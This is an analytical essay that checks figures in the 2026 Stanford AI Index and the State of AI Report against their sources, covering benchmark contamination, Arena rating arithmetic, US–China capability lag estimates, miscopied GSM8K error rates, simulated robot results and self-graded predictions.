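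Models may have had information that people lacked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled which software version had introduced a setting that the tests required but the problem description did not mention. OpenAI then used another model to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce material from the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, which suggests that these were in their training data. Comparing a model's score with a human baseline is unfair if only the model has had access to the answers.

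OpenAI had a competitive interest in the criticism, since a model from its competitor Anthropic led the Index's ranking. But the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems, and it made major changes to its testing software in February 2026, which makes scores from before and after harder to compare.

Other evidence still suggests that AI improved at programming in 2025. On Terminal-Bench, where agents do a developer's work through typed commands, the best score rose from 20% to 77.3% in a year. Stanford HAI could have led with that result, which doesn't depend on a human baseline.

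### Arena ratings as percentages

The AI Index compares countries by the Arena ratings of their best models. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 2.7% American lead in the report's second takeaway is the 39-point difference divided by the Chinese model's rating.

The division has no clear meaning, because the zero on this kind of rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, no ranking or prediction would change, but the two models would have 503 and 464 points, and the American lead would become 8.4%. If Arena added 1,000 points instead, the lead would fall to 1.6%. The Celsius scale also has an arbitrary zero, so a day at 20 degrees is ten degrees warmer than a day at 10, but not twice as warm.

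Only the difference between two ratings carries information. On the chess scale that Arena imitates, it translates into an expected share of wins:

expected share of votes for the higher-rated model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the difference in points. For D = 39, the term 10^(−39/400) is about 0.80, and 1 ÷ 1.80 is about 0.556, so voters would prefer Claude Opus 4.6 about 55.6% of the time, leaving ties aside. The same formula applies to the other gaps that Stanford HAI gives as percentages.

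| Comparison | Date | Difference in points | Stanford HAI's percentage | Expected share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model and best open-weight model | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73.1% |
| Best closed model and best open-weight model | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Best closed model and best open-weight model | March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57.0% |
| Best US model and best Chinese model | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 50.7% |
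| Best US model and best Chinese model | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |

The percentages are inconsistent within the chapter. In the list of highlights, the 49-point gap between closed models and open-weight models (which users can download and run on their own computers) is 3.3%, which is the gap divided by the higher rating. In the main text it is 3.4%, which is the gap divided by the lower rating.

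Stanford HAI has good reasons for using Arena. Its ratings put models from different years and countries on one scale, even when those models never took the same test, and voters can judge qualities such as clarity and helpfulness. Stanford HAI recommends treating Arena as a complement to other tests, not as an absolute score, because voters may favor style over correctness. Percentages are more familiar to most readers than chess ratings, but the expected share of votes would give them a meaningful percentage.

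### Has the gap between the US and China closed?

The wording of the takeaway is hard to reconcile with the Arena figures behind it. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the leading American model in February 2025. Thirteen months later, the gap had grown to 39 points, though it was still much smaller than in 2023.

Stanford HAI describes two very similar patterns in opposite ways in consecutive highlights of the chapter. It says the gap between closed and open-weight models "reopened" when it grew from 0.5% to 3.3%, and that the gap between the United States and China has "effectively closed" at 2.7%, after a low of 0.4%. In votes, a 3.3% gap corresponds to the higher-rated model winning 57.0% of the time, and a 2.7% gap to 55.6%.

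The takeaway fits chatbot users' preferences reasonably well. Many people would not notice a lead of five votes to four in daily use. But votes may understate differences in ability. If most prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well, voters will choose between them almost at random, even if one model is much better at difficult work. Tests with right and wrong answers are a useful check on this.

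CAISI ran such a check in April 2026, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. To combine the results of many tests, it used item response theory, a method from educational research that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In CAISI's version, model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance on anything easier. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task.

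On this scale GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The zero is as arbitrary as Arena's, and Stanford HAI's method of division would give GPT-5.5 a lead of 57.5% over DeepSeek. A fairer comparison with the Index uses Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model in March. The difference of 199 points means that its odds of solving a given task were about three times DeepSeek's. Its odds of winning a vote against the best Chinese model on Arena were only 1.25 to 1. (The Chinese models differ, since CAISI did not include Dola-Seed in this evaluation.)

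The size of the gap varies greatly between CAISI's individual tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
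| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek almost ties with Claude Opus 4.6 in science and beats it in mathematics, but it falls well behind on the last three tests. Saturation explains part of this difference, and training on familiar questions may explain some of the rest. PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not public, so developers have had little chance to train on them. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test programming, yet GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by seven points on the public test and by 34 on the private one. On the tests in DeepSeek's own technical report, the model roughly matched American models that were two months old.

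CAISI has an interest in the result. Its parent standards agency, NIST, describes CAISI as a key part of its work to advance American leadership in AI. Outsiders also cannot inspect the questions on a private test. In its favour, CAISI committed to the set of tests before it knew the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out errors in its set-up. In an earlier evaluation with a similar result, CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model up to that time but still behind the leading American models.

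Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, American developers made every model at the frontier of this index from 2023 to the end of its data in December 2025. That conflicts with Stanford HAI's statement that American and Chinese models have "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". DeepSeek-R1, which came within five points of the top on Arena, scored about three points less than OpenAI's o1 on Epoch AI's index. Stanford HAI may be right about the lead in Arena votes, but it describes this as a lead in "AI model performance".

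### Counting the gap in months

CAISI and Epoch AI both express the gap as the time since an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. This avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero, and readers can understand it without knowing the scale. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute also estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. For most of 2025, its estimate had been six to ten months. Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models regardless of country and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

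| Estimate by | Period | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight and closed frontier | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed, any country | 4 months on average |

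The estimates do not all measure the same thing, and even one set of scores can give several estimates of the lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains that this happens because new models arrive at intervals and seldom have equal scores. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January, its successor scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The lag is eight months if counted from the American model just below the Chinese one, and two months if counted from the one just above it. A straight line between the American scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the lag five months. scaling01 prefers such fitted lines, and CAISI uses them for its long-term comparison.

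A fitted line can also be used to convert points into months. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In the data up to December 2025, the top American model, Gemini 3 Pro, had 154.0 points and the top Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, had 145.3. The difference of 8.7 points corresponds to about seven and a half months, close to Epoch AI's average. The gap between open-weight and closed models, however, has averaged eight points in 2026, which would be almost seven months at the same pace, but Epoch AI's direct estimate is four months. Faster progress at the frontier in 2026 could explain the difference, because each point would then represent less time.

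The best evidence for Stanford HAI's claim came after its report, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only two newer American models, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) put the gap at "just a few months".

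The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model remained well behind the leading American systems on the cybersecurity tasks. The result covers only cybersecurity, but it repeats what CAISI found with DeepSeek in the spring, when the Chinese model was close on some tests and far behind on others.

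Whether a lag of four to eight months counts as "effectively closed" depends on how fast the field is moving. The best Terminal-Bench score almost quadrupled in the year before the Index appeared, so a country half a year behind could be using noticeably weaker programming agents. The broader tests did not support the word "closed" in March 2026, when Stanford HAI took its ratings from Arena, though Kimi K3 may have shortened the lag since then.

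## Figures in the 2026 AI Index checked against their sources

Several claims in the technical chapter of the 2026 AI Index do not match their evidence. Stanford HAI reports that up to 42% of the questions in a widely used benchmark are invalid, but someone produced that figure by turning a count into a percentage. It reports that robots succeed in 12% of real household tasks, but the robots worked in simulated homes. It also reports that no model had reached the human baseline on a test of learning from videos, but the leaderboard lacked the year's strongest models.

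Such errors can enter a report in several ways. A copying error changes the number. A description error attaches the source's number to the wrong thing. A coverage error occurs when the source lacks results that could change the conclusion, so even a perfect copy can mislead.

### The 42% error rate on GSM8K

In the chapter's highlights, Stanford HAI warns of "error rates up to 42% on widely used evaluations". The 42% rate is for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the Index charted until 2025. The lowest rate in the same chart is 2%, for the high school mathematics questions in MMLU.

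In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to find faulty questions without having experts read thousands of them. For GSM8K, they collected the right and wrong answers of 90 language models to 997 questions. They relied on the equation CAISI used to compare American and Chinese models, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty.

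If the equation holds, a more able model has a better chance on every question. Models that get one question right should therefore tend to get the others right too, and the correlation between any two questions should not be negative. When strong models miss a question that weak models answer correctly, something may be wrong with the wording or the answer key. Truong and colleagues ranked the questions by their average correlation with all the others and passed the fifty most suspicious to an expert. For GSM8K the expert was a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment. They then calculated:

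precision@50 = faulty questions among the 50 flagged ÷ 50

This number measures how well the method finds faults, not how many faults a benchmark has. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are faulty. Its error rate is 5%, but a perfect method would flag exactly those 50 and score 100%. A better method raises the number even if the benchmark stays the same. Truong and colleagues observed this on GSM8K, where precision rose as they included more models from more organisations. Stanford HAI nevertheless describes the results as the proportion of invalid questions in each benchmark.

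Besides the description error, the Index almost certainly contains a copying error, in which somebody copied counts of questions and added percent signs. Truong and colleagues explain in their chart's caption that the number beside each bar is the count of invalid questions among the 50 inspected, and that one question corresponds to 2%. A count of 42 is therefore 84%, the highest precision they report. The Index also shows 9% for one benchmark, 23% for another and 31% for a third, but any share of 50 questions has to be an even percentage. The same paragraph of the Index mentions that the method achieved "up to 84% precision", so it appears to give one result twice, as 42% and as 84%.

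The table treats the Index's figures as counts. The last column shows each count divided by the number of questions in the whole benchmark, which is the lowest share of faulty questions consistent with the inspections.

| Benchmark | Questions | Figure in the Index | Share of the 50 flagged | Minimum share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 997 | 42% | 84% | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five subjects | 565 | 31% | 62% | 5.5% |
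| ThaiExam | 560 | 26% | 52% | 4.6% |
| MedQA | 998 | 23% | 46% | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench | 5,693 | 9% | 18% | 0.2% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 261 | 6% | 12% | 2.3% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 252 | 6% | 12% | 2.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 2% | 4% | 0.4% |
| MMLU, high school mathematics | 271 | 2% | 4% | 0.7% |

GSM8K is no longer the worst benchmark in the last column. Even this ranking is weak, because fifty questions make up a fifth of the clinical knowledge set but less than a hundredth of AIR-Bench, a test of AI safety. The inspections also differed, with two licensed medical professionals judging the medical questions and the OpenBookQA reviewers relying on public sources such as Wikipedia.

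The error rate of GSM8K depends on what counts as an error. Truong and colleagues report that an earlier review, which looked for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys, found an error rate of about 5%. But the labels they took from that review mark 88 of the 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. Their own definition also includes grading faults, where the grading software rejects a correct answer.

One GSM8K problem asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The grading software accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" as wrong. The question itself is sound, and a better grading program would fix the fault. To see how common such cases are, Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 questions, and people inspected the results. About 30 were invalid, 93.3% of them because of grading faults. The rest were roughly one ambiguous question and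 one wrong answer key.

| Questions examined | Faults counted | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K in the earlier review, as summarised by Truong and colleagues | Wording and answer key | About 5% |
| 997 questions with labels from that review | Wording and answer key | 8.8% |
| The first 100 questions | Wording, answer key and grading | About 30% |
| The 50 most suspicious questions | Wording, answer key and grading | 84% |

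Either of the first two rows would help a teacher judge whether the problems are sound. The third would help someone decide whether to trust scores from HELM, the public leaderboard that supplied the models' answers. The Index's 42% does not answer either question, although it is closer to the 30%.

The broader warning about unreliable benchmarks still holds despite the mistake. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the earlier review and the second-highest after it. Faults in a small share of the questions can therefore greatly change a model's rank, especially when most models score close to 100%.

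The editors could have asked the paper's authors, who are all at Stanford. Stanford HAI thanks Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's last author, for contributing to the technical chapter and Sang Truong, the paper's first author, for contributing to the chapter on medicine. Koyejo and Truong may not have seen the paragraph before publication.

### Robots and "real household tasks"

The 12% figure for robots is correct but wrongly described. In the chapter's highlights, Stanford HAI writes that robots succeed in "only 12% of real household tasks", against 89.4% on RLBench, a benchmark that runs in simulation. The 12% also comes from a simulation, BEHAVIOR-1K, which Stanford HAI describes in the robotics section of the same chapter as "a simulation benchmark built around real human needs". Both figures measure how well software controls a simulated robot, but most readers will take "real household tasks"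 to mean that physical robots were tested in homes.

BEHAVIOR-1K consists of 1,000 activities based on a survey of the chores people would like robots to do. The robot performs them in simulated homes, where it has to move around and handle objects over a long series of steps.

The headline is based on the 12.4% of tasks completed by Robot Learning Collective, the winning team in a 2025 contest. The other four teams on the chart completed between 5.2% and 11.4%. Stanford HAI also gives each team's Q-score, which includes partial credit for the subgoals a robot achieves. If a chore consists of putting away three cups and closing a cupboard, a robot that puts away the cups but leaves the cupboard open gets a Q-score of 75% but fails the task. The winning team's Q-score was about 26%, roughly twice the percentage of tasks it completed.

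RLBench contains much shorter tasks, such as picking up objects, stacking them or operating a simple mechanism. The Index uses 18 of these tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each for the system to learn from. The best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4%, with a method called EquAct.

Stanford HAI presents the difference, both at the front of the report and in the chapter, as one between "predictable lab settings and unpredictable household environments". The length of the tasks could explain much of it. Suppose a robot completes each short step with a probability of 89.4%, that the steps are independent, and that one failure ruins the chore. Its chance of completing a 19-step chore is then 0.894¹⁹, or about 12%. Real chores don't fit these assumptions exactly, and a good robot can recover from some mistakes, but longer tasks alone could lower the success rate from 89% to 12%,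 even in a predictable setting.

The claim that robots fail at most household tasks may well be true anyway. A physical kitchen adds slippery objects, worn parts and bad lighting, so success there could be lower than 12%. It could also be higher if a manufacturer chose a few suitable chores and trained its robot on them. The chapter's clearest evidence about a physical robot is Figure AI's Figure 02, which loaded more than 90,000 parts during 11 months at a BMW plant. That would have been a fairer example of success in a controlled environment than RLBench, but Stanford HAI gives no failure rate for it, so there is no percentage to compare with the 12%.

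In the takeaway at the front of the full report, Stanford HAI writes only of "household tasks", without the word "real". Other organisations have nevertheless repeated the stronger version. The United Nations University's summary, *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, repeats the claim about real household tasks and recommends the Index as a rigorously sourced account. Its readers have no reason to suspect that the 12% figure comes from a simulation.

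### Video-MMMU and the missing models

Video-MMMU has 300 expert-level educational videos that average about eight and a half minutes. Its questions ask for details from a video, test understanding of the concept it explains, or require applying the lesson to a new problem. People scored 74.4%. Stanford HAI states that "no model has reached the human baseline" as of 2025, and that the best one, Keye-VL-1.5-8B, scored 66%.

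The Video-MMMU chart's entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all date from 2024, although newer models from these companies appear elsewhere in the chapter. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are both in the MMLU-Pro ranking, and Gemini 3 Pro also leads the Arena ranking for images.

The chart appears to be missing newer models. Its best model from 2024 is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 65.8%. If the chart showed the state of the art, the best Video-MMMU score would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points during 2025. Over the same period, the best score rose by ten points on MMMU, which tests similar subjects with still images. Some of the Video-MMMU questions that ask viewers to apply a lesson even reuse MMMU problems. Models could have improved on images without improving on video, but the absence of newer models is a simpler explanation.

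A leaderboard can become outdated in this way without anyone making a mistake. A benchmark's paper usually reports results for the leading models of the day. After that, most benchmark teams don't have the money or time to test every new release, so they depend on other people to send in results. Small research groups have a good reason to submit because a high place on a public table brings them attention, while large companies have less to gain because they can publish scores in their own announcements. All eight models that the chart lists under 2025 come from outside the three big American developers. New entries make the table look current even as its top score falls further behind what the best models can do.

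As Stanford HAI words it, this is a claim about every model in existence. One published score above 74.4%, from OpenAI for GPT-5 or from Google for Gemini 3 Pro, would disprove it. The editors could have used such a score under their own rules, since they accept company disclosures and assume they are accurate.

The same gap affects a second finding. The benchmark also measures how much a test-taker improves after watching the video. Human experts gained 33.1 percentage points and the best model gained 15.6. Stanford HAI concludes that models learn only about half as much as people, but that model is GPT-4o, also from 2024.

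### What Stanford HAI has corrected

Stanford HAI deserves credit for making these checks possible. It prints a source under almost every chart, and many footnotes give the exact web address. The chart of invalid questions keeps the original paper's label, "Precision@50", which is enough to make a careful reader wonder what it measures. The definition of the Q-score is in a footnote on the same page as the robot results. Stanford HAI's web page for the edition, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), links to a public folder with the data behind the charts.

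Each kind of error needs a different check. A second person with the original chart can find a copying error in a few minutes. A description error takes longer to find, because somebody has to read how the researchers obtained the number. A coverage error takes the most work, because the missing result is not in the source. For Video-MMMU, an editor would have to check several companies' announcements, and check them again just before publication.

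Stanford HAI has changed the 2026 edition since publishing it on 13 April, so corrections are possible. An early copy of the first chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), differs in several places from a later file of the full report.

| Claim | Early copy | Later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models from the United States in 2025 | 50 | 59 |
| Notable AI models from China | 30 | 35 |
| Notable AI models from South Korea | 5 | 8 |
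| People whose drinking water needs GPT-4o's annual water use may exceed | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| Invalid questions in GSM8K | 42% | 42% |
| Robots' success in "real household tasks" | 12% | 12% |
| Best Video-MMMU score, with no model at the human baseline | 66% | 66% |

The Index's count of South Korean models changed after the country's Ministry of Science and ICT asked for additional verification. On 23 April, the ministry announced that the Index had omitted some Korean models and that the count would rise from five to eight, according to the Korean technology news site DigitalToday (2026). Four of the eight models come from LG AI Research. Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) adds that the new count includes all five models from the government's own programme to develop Korean AI.

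The American and Chinese counts also rose, because Stanford HAI took a fresh copy of Epoch AI's database. A footnote gives the date of the data as 12 February in the early version and 22 April in the later one. The American count rose by nine but the worldwide total rose by only seven, from 95 to 102, so new models can't explain the whole change. Epoch AI may have added countries to models that had none, and a model with authors in two countries counts for both.

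The new water figure is a tenth of the old one, apparently because a misplaced decimal point was corrected. Unlike the model counts, it has no new data date to explain the change.

The pattern suggests that Stanford HAI fixes errors when someone reports them, and that people report them when they have a reason to care. A ministry that pays for AI models will notice when an international ranking leaves them out. Nobody loses a place in a ranking because of the GSM8K figure, and a robotics company might benefit if readers think the 12% came from real kitchens. OpenAI and Google would have a reason to complain about Video-MMMU if their newer models had done well on it, but they have many better-known benchmarks to advertise.

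Readers also have no easy way to see what has changed. The opening pages of the later file, from the cover to the takeaways, contain no list of corrections, and the recommended citation still gives the date as April 2026. Two officials could accurately cite the 2026 AI Index for the number of notable American models and give different figures, 50 and 59, depending on which file they used. The later file is also inconsistent about the best score at reading analogue clocks, which it gives as 50.1% in the takeaways and 50.6% in the highlights of the technical chapter.

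Stanford HAI promises "unbiased, rigorously vetted, broadly sourced data" on its web page. A dated list of changes would make that promise easier to believe. Each correction would take only a few lines, and anyone who had quoted an old figure could check whether it still holds. Until such a list exists, the Korean case suggests that writing to the editors can lead to a correction.

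## The State of AI Report and its graded predictions

The State of AI Report collects the papers, product releases and charts that Nathan Benaich of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital considers most important each year. It doesn't follow a fixed set of benchmarks, so readers can rarely compare one edition line by line with the next. Each edition ends with up to ten predictions for the year ahead, which readers can check, and Benaich and his team publish a grade for each one a year later.

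The ninth edition of the slide deck appeared on 8 October 2026, with sections on research, industry, politics and safety, followed by the predictions. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) was the first edition with a separate safety section, and *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) added a survey of people who work with AI. The deck grew from about 160 slides in 2023 to about 300 in 2025.

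Benaich has a doctorate in cancer research and works with a small team that changes from year to year. In the 2025 deck, Benaich names three collaborators: a technology policy fellow at Stanford, a graduate student in computing and the founder of a project that tracks AI. Air Street Capital advertised for a research assistant on the 2026 edition in its *Full Reference for LLMs*, a web page written for AI models to read. The job paid up to $3,000 for about 30 days' work between July and September, including making charts, checking facts and coordinating the reviewers. Twelve people reviewed the 2024 edition, including one who had been on the team the year before, and seventeen reviewed the 2025 edition.

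### What goes into the deck

In 2024, Benaich described the report as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen". A typical slide has an opinionated headline, a short summary, a few bullet points and a chart. One slide from that year is about whether neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with a program that follows logical rules, are making a comeback. Its evidence is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, compared with 10 for the next best AI.

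Benaich put the score on the slide to support a point about method, and he has no obligation to return to those 30 problems. In 2025 his main evidence on mathematics was that OpenAI and Google models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) turned to open research problems and counted nine solutions in a collection kept by Epoch AI, four by AI alone and five by people and AI together. The three editions make it clear that AI had become much better at mathematics, but their results come from different tasks, so they don't show how fast it improved or whether the pace changed.

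### Who leads, from one edition to the next

The State of AI Report covers which company has the best model every year, so this topic is a fair test of whether readers can build a trend from the report. In 2025 Benaich wrote that OpenAI "retained a narrow frontier lead". In 2026 he described a three-way race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Edition | Claim about the best models | Main evidence |
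|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 is the "uncontested most generally capable AI model" | OpenAI's own tests, including exams written for people |
| 2024 | The leading laboratories converge, but OpenAI keeps an edge with o1 | Benchmarks, public leaderboards and OpenAI's results for o1 |
| 2025 | OpenAI leads narrowly; DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are within a few points on reasoning and coding | Arena and Artificial Analysis |
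| 2026 | Anthropic leads on one ranking and Google on another | Artificial Analysis and Arena |

The evidence in the last two rows comes from the same two sources, so a reader can follow the order of the companies. The gaps between them are harder to work out because "narrow" and "a few points" are not scores. The 2026 sentence about the frontier no longer mentions the Chinese developers. They may have fallen behind, or Benaich may have changed the cut-off for inclusion. The report doesn't settle which, so a reader would have to compare the scores for both dates from Artificial Analysis and Arena.

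The sources are also open to question. In *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Artificial Analysis acceptable for anyone who insists on a single number, but dismissed Arena as "dead".

Figures can mislead even when the report gives them in both years. In its launch essay for the 2025 edition, Air Street Press (2025), the firm's publication, gave doubling times for the capability a customer gets per dollar: 3.4 months for Google and 5.8 for OpenAI. In 2026 Benaich cited an estimate by Epoch AI that reaching a fixed benchmark score becomes roughly 13 times cheaper each year. A doubling time of T months can be converted into a yearly rate:

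yearly improvement = 2^(12/T)

The 2025 figures come to about 11.5-fold a year for Google and 4.2-fold for OpenAI. Comparing them with Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate doesn't show that progress sped up, because they describe individual companies, while Epoch AI's estimate describes the cheapest way to reach a score with any company's model. Epoch AI's estimate also starts in 2023, so it already covers the period of the earlier figures. The usable trend is the one within Epoch AI's own data.

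### How the grading works

According to the State of AI Report website, each prediction should contain "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", and the next edition grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason. A partial was right in direction but failed a condition, for instance because the event was too small or involved a different company. The website gives two accuracy figures, one that counts only hits and another that gives partials half credit.

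| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
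| All | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The 2025 predictions did worst when only full hits are counted. If partial hits get half credit, they score slightly higher than the 2018 predictions, because five of the thirteen partial hits on record are from the 2025 edition.

In an analysis from July 2026, before the latest grades, the team found that its predictions about industry scored 75% with half credit and those about research scored 63%. Predictions about investment scored only 38%, though there were only four of them. The team attributes many of the misses to timing. In 2023, for example, Benaich predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. He graded this a miss in 2024, but according to the website it came true later.

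### A hit, a miss and a disputed grade

In October 2024, just after OpenAI's o1 had set a new standard on reasoning tests, Benaich predicted that an open-source alternative would beat it on a range of reasoning benchmarks within a year. OpenAI had reported that o1 scored about 84 on a mathematics competition, against 13 for GPT-4o. About three months after the prediction, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and reported higher scores than o1's on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek produced these figures itself, but the prediction specified the model to beat, the kind of test and the deadline, so few people would dispute the grade.

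The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* names this correct prediction the best in the record by difficulty, but Mowshowitz called it an easy one.

In the same edition, Benaich predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as their makers struggled to find a market, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The team calls this its worst recent miss and says it underestimated how strongly a popular story attracts capital.

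The most doubtful grade concerns computer chips. In the 2023 deck, Benaich predicted that a large AI company such as OpenAI "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company", meaning a maker of chips for running models after training. The 2024 deck words the prediction as "acquires or builds" and grades it a hit. As evidence, Benaich wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly raising huge sums for such a project, and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were continuing to develop their own chips. He cited no acquisition. Adding "or builds" also made the prediction far easier to meet, since "continuing" implies that those four companies were already designing chips.

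This is hard to square with the website's promise that the team never edits a prediction after publication. The full scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, mentions in brackets that the 2024 deck broadened the wording, but it prints the broader version as the prediction. People had bet play money on the original. A copy of one market, Manifold's *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip* company, shows traders giving a 31% chance that Benaich would grade it as met. Anyone who bet against it because they expected no acquisition would have been right that none happened but wrong about the grade.

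### How much self-grading changes the score

Several other grades look generous under the team's own definitions. The table shows six that a stricter grader could change.

| Prediction | What the team recorded | Published grade | Stricter grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: a small model matches the best ImageNet score, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters | 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters | Hit | Partial |
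| 2023: a large AI company acquires a chip company | Fundraising and in-house chips | Hit | Miss |
| 2023: an AI-generated song enters the US top 10 or a Spotify list of 2024 hits | An earlier song, and another that reached number 27 in Germany | Hit | Partial |
| 2023: authorities investigate an AI media company over the 2024 US election | "Not yet, but there's still time" | Partial | Miss |
| 2025: a major laboratory returns to open models to win over the US administration | Open models from Poolside and Nvidia, and a commitment from Reflection | Hit | Partial |
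| 2025: the Supreme Court finds a Trump order against state AI laws unconstitutional | An order, but no such ruling | Partial | Miss |

Before grading the last of these predictions, the team wrote in State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* that lower-court rulings would support a partial grade, and that if the cases did not reach the Supreme Court in time, "the miss is ours". The published reason for the grade mentions no court rulings.

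With all six changes, the record would fall from 33 hits (48%) to 29 (42%), and the figure with half credit would fall from 57% to 52%. These drops are noticeable but modest, and other readers think the team grades itself too harshly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that Benaich could have claimed seven or eight hits out of ten for the 2024 predictions instead of five. Mowshowitz found the grading "tough but fair" and trusted it enough to use it to settle the prediction markets he set up for the following year.

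In October 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that the team had answered "No" to two of the 2024 predictions, on investment by foreign states and on Europe's AI Act. The scorecard now lists both as partials. He may have shortened a partial to a no, or somebody may have changed the grades, though the team says on its website that it never does so quietly. The discrepancy changes the score by one point out of ten if partials get half credit.

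### What the score lacks without probabilities

A hit rate of 48% would be excellent if the predictions were long shots but poor if they were near certainties, and Benaich does not say how likely he thinks each one is. The team argues that most of its predictions are of unlikely events and that "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". That is true of most of the list, but four predicted little change: deep learning would continue to dominate, self-driving cars would stay mostly in development, global governance of AI would make limited progress, and Nvidia's challengers would not dent its position. Three of the four were hits and the other was a partial.

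With probabilities, outsiders could use a standard measure such as the Brier score. For each prediction it takes the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and averages the squared differences:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

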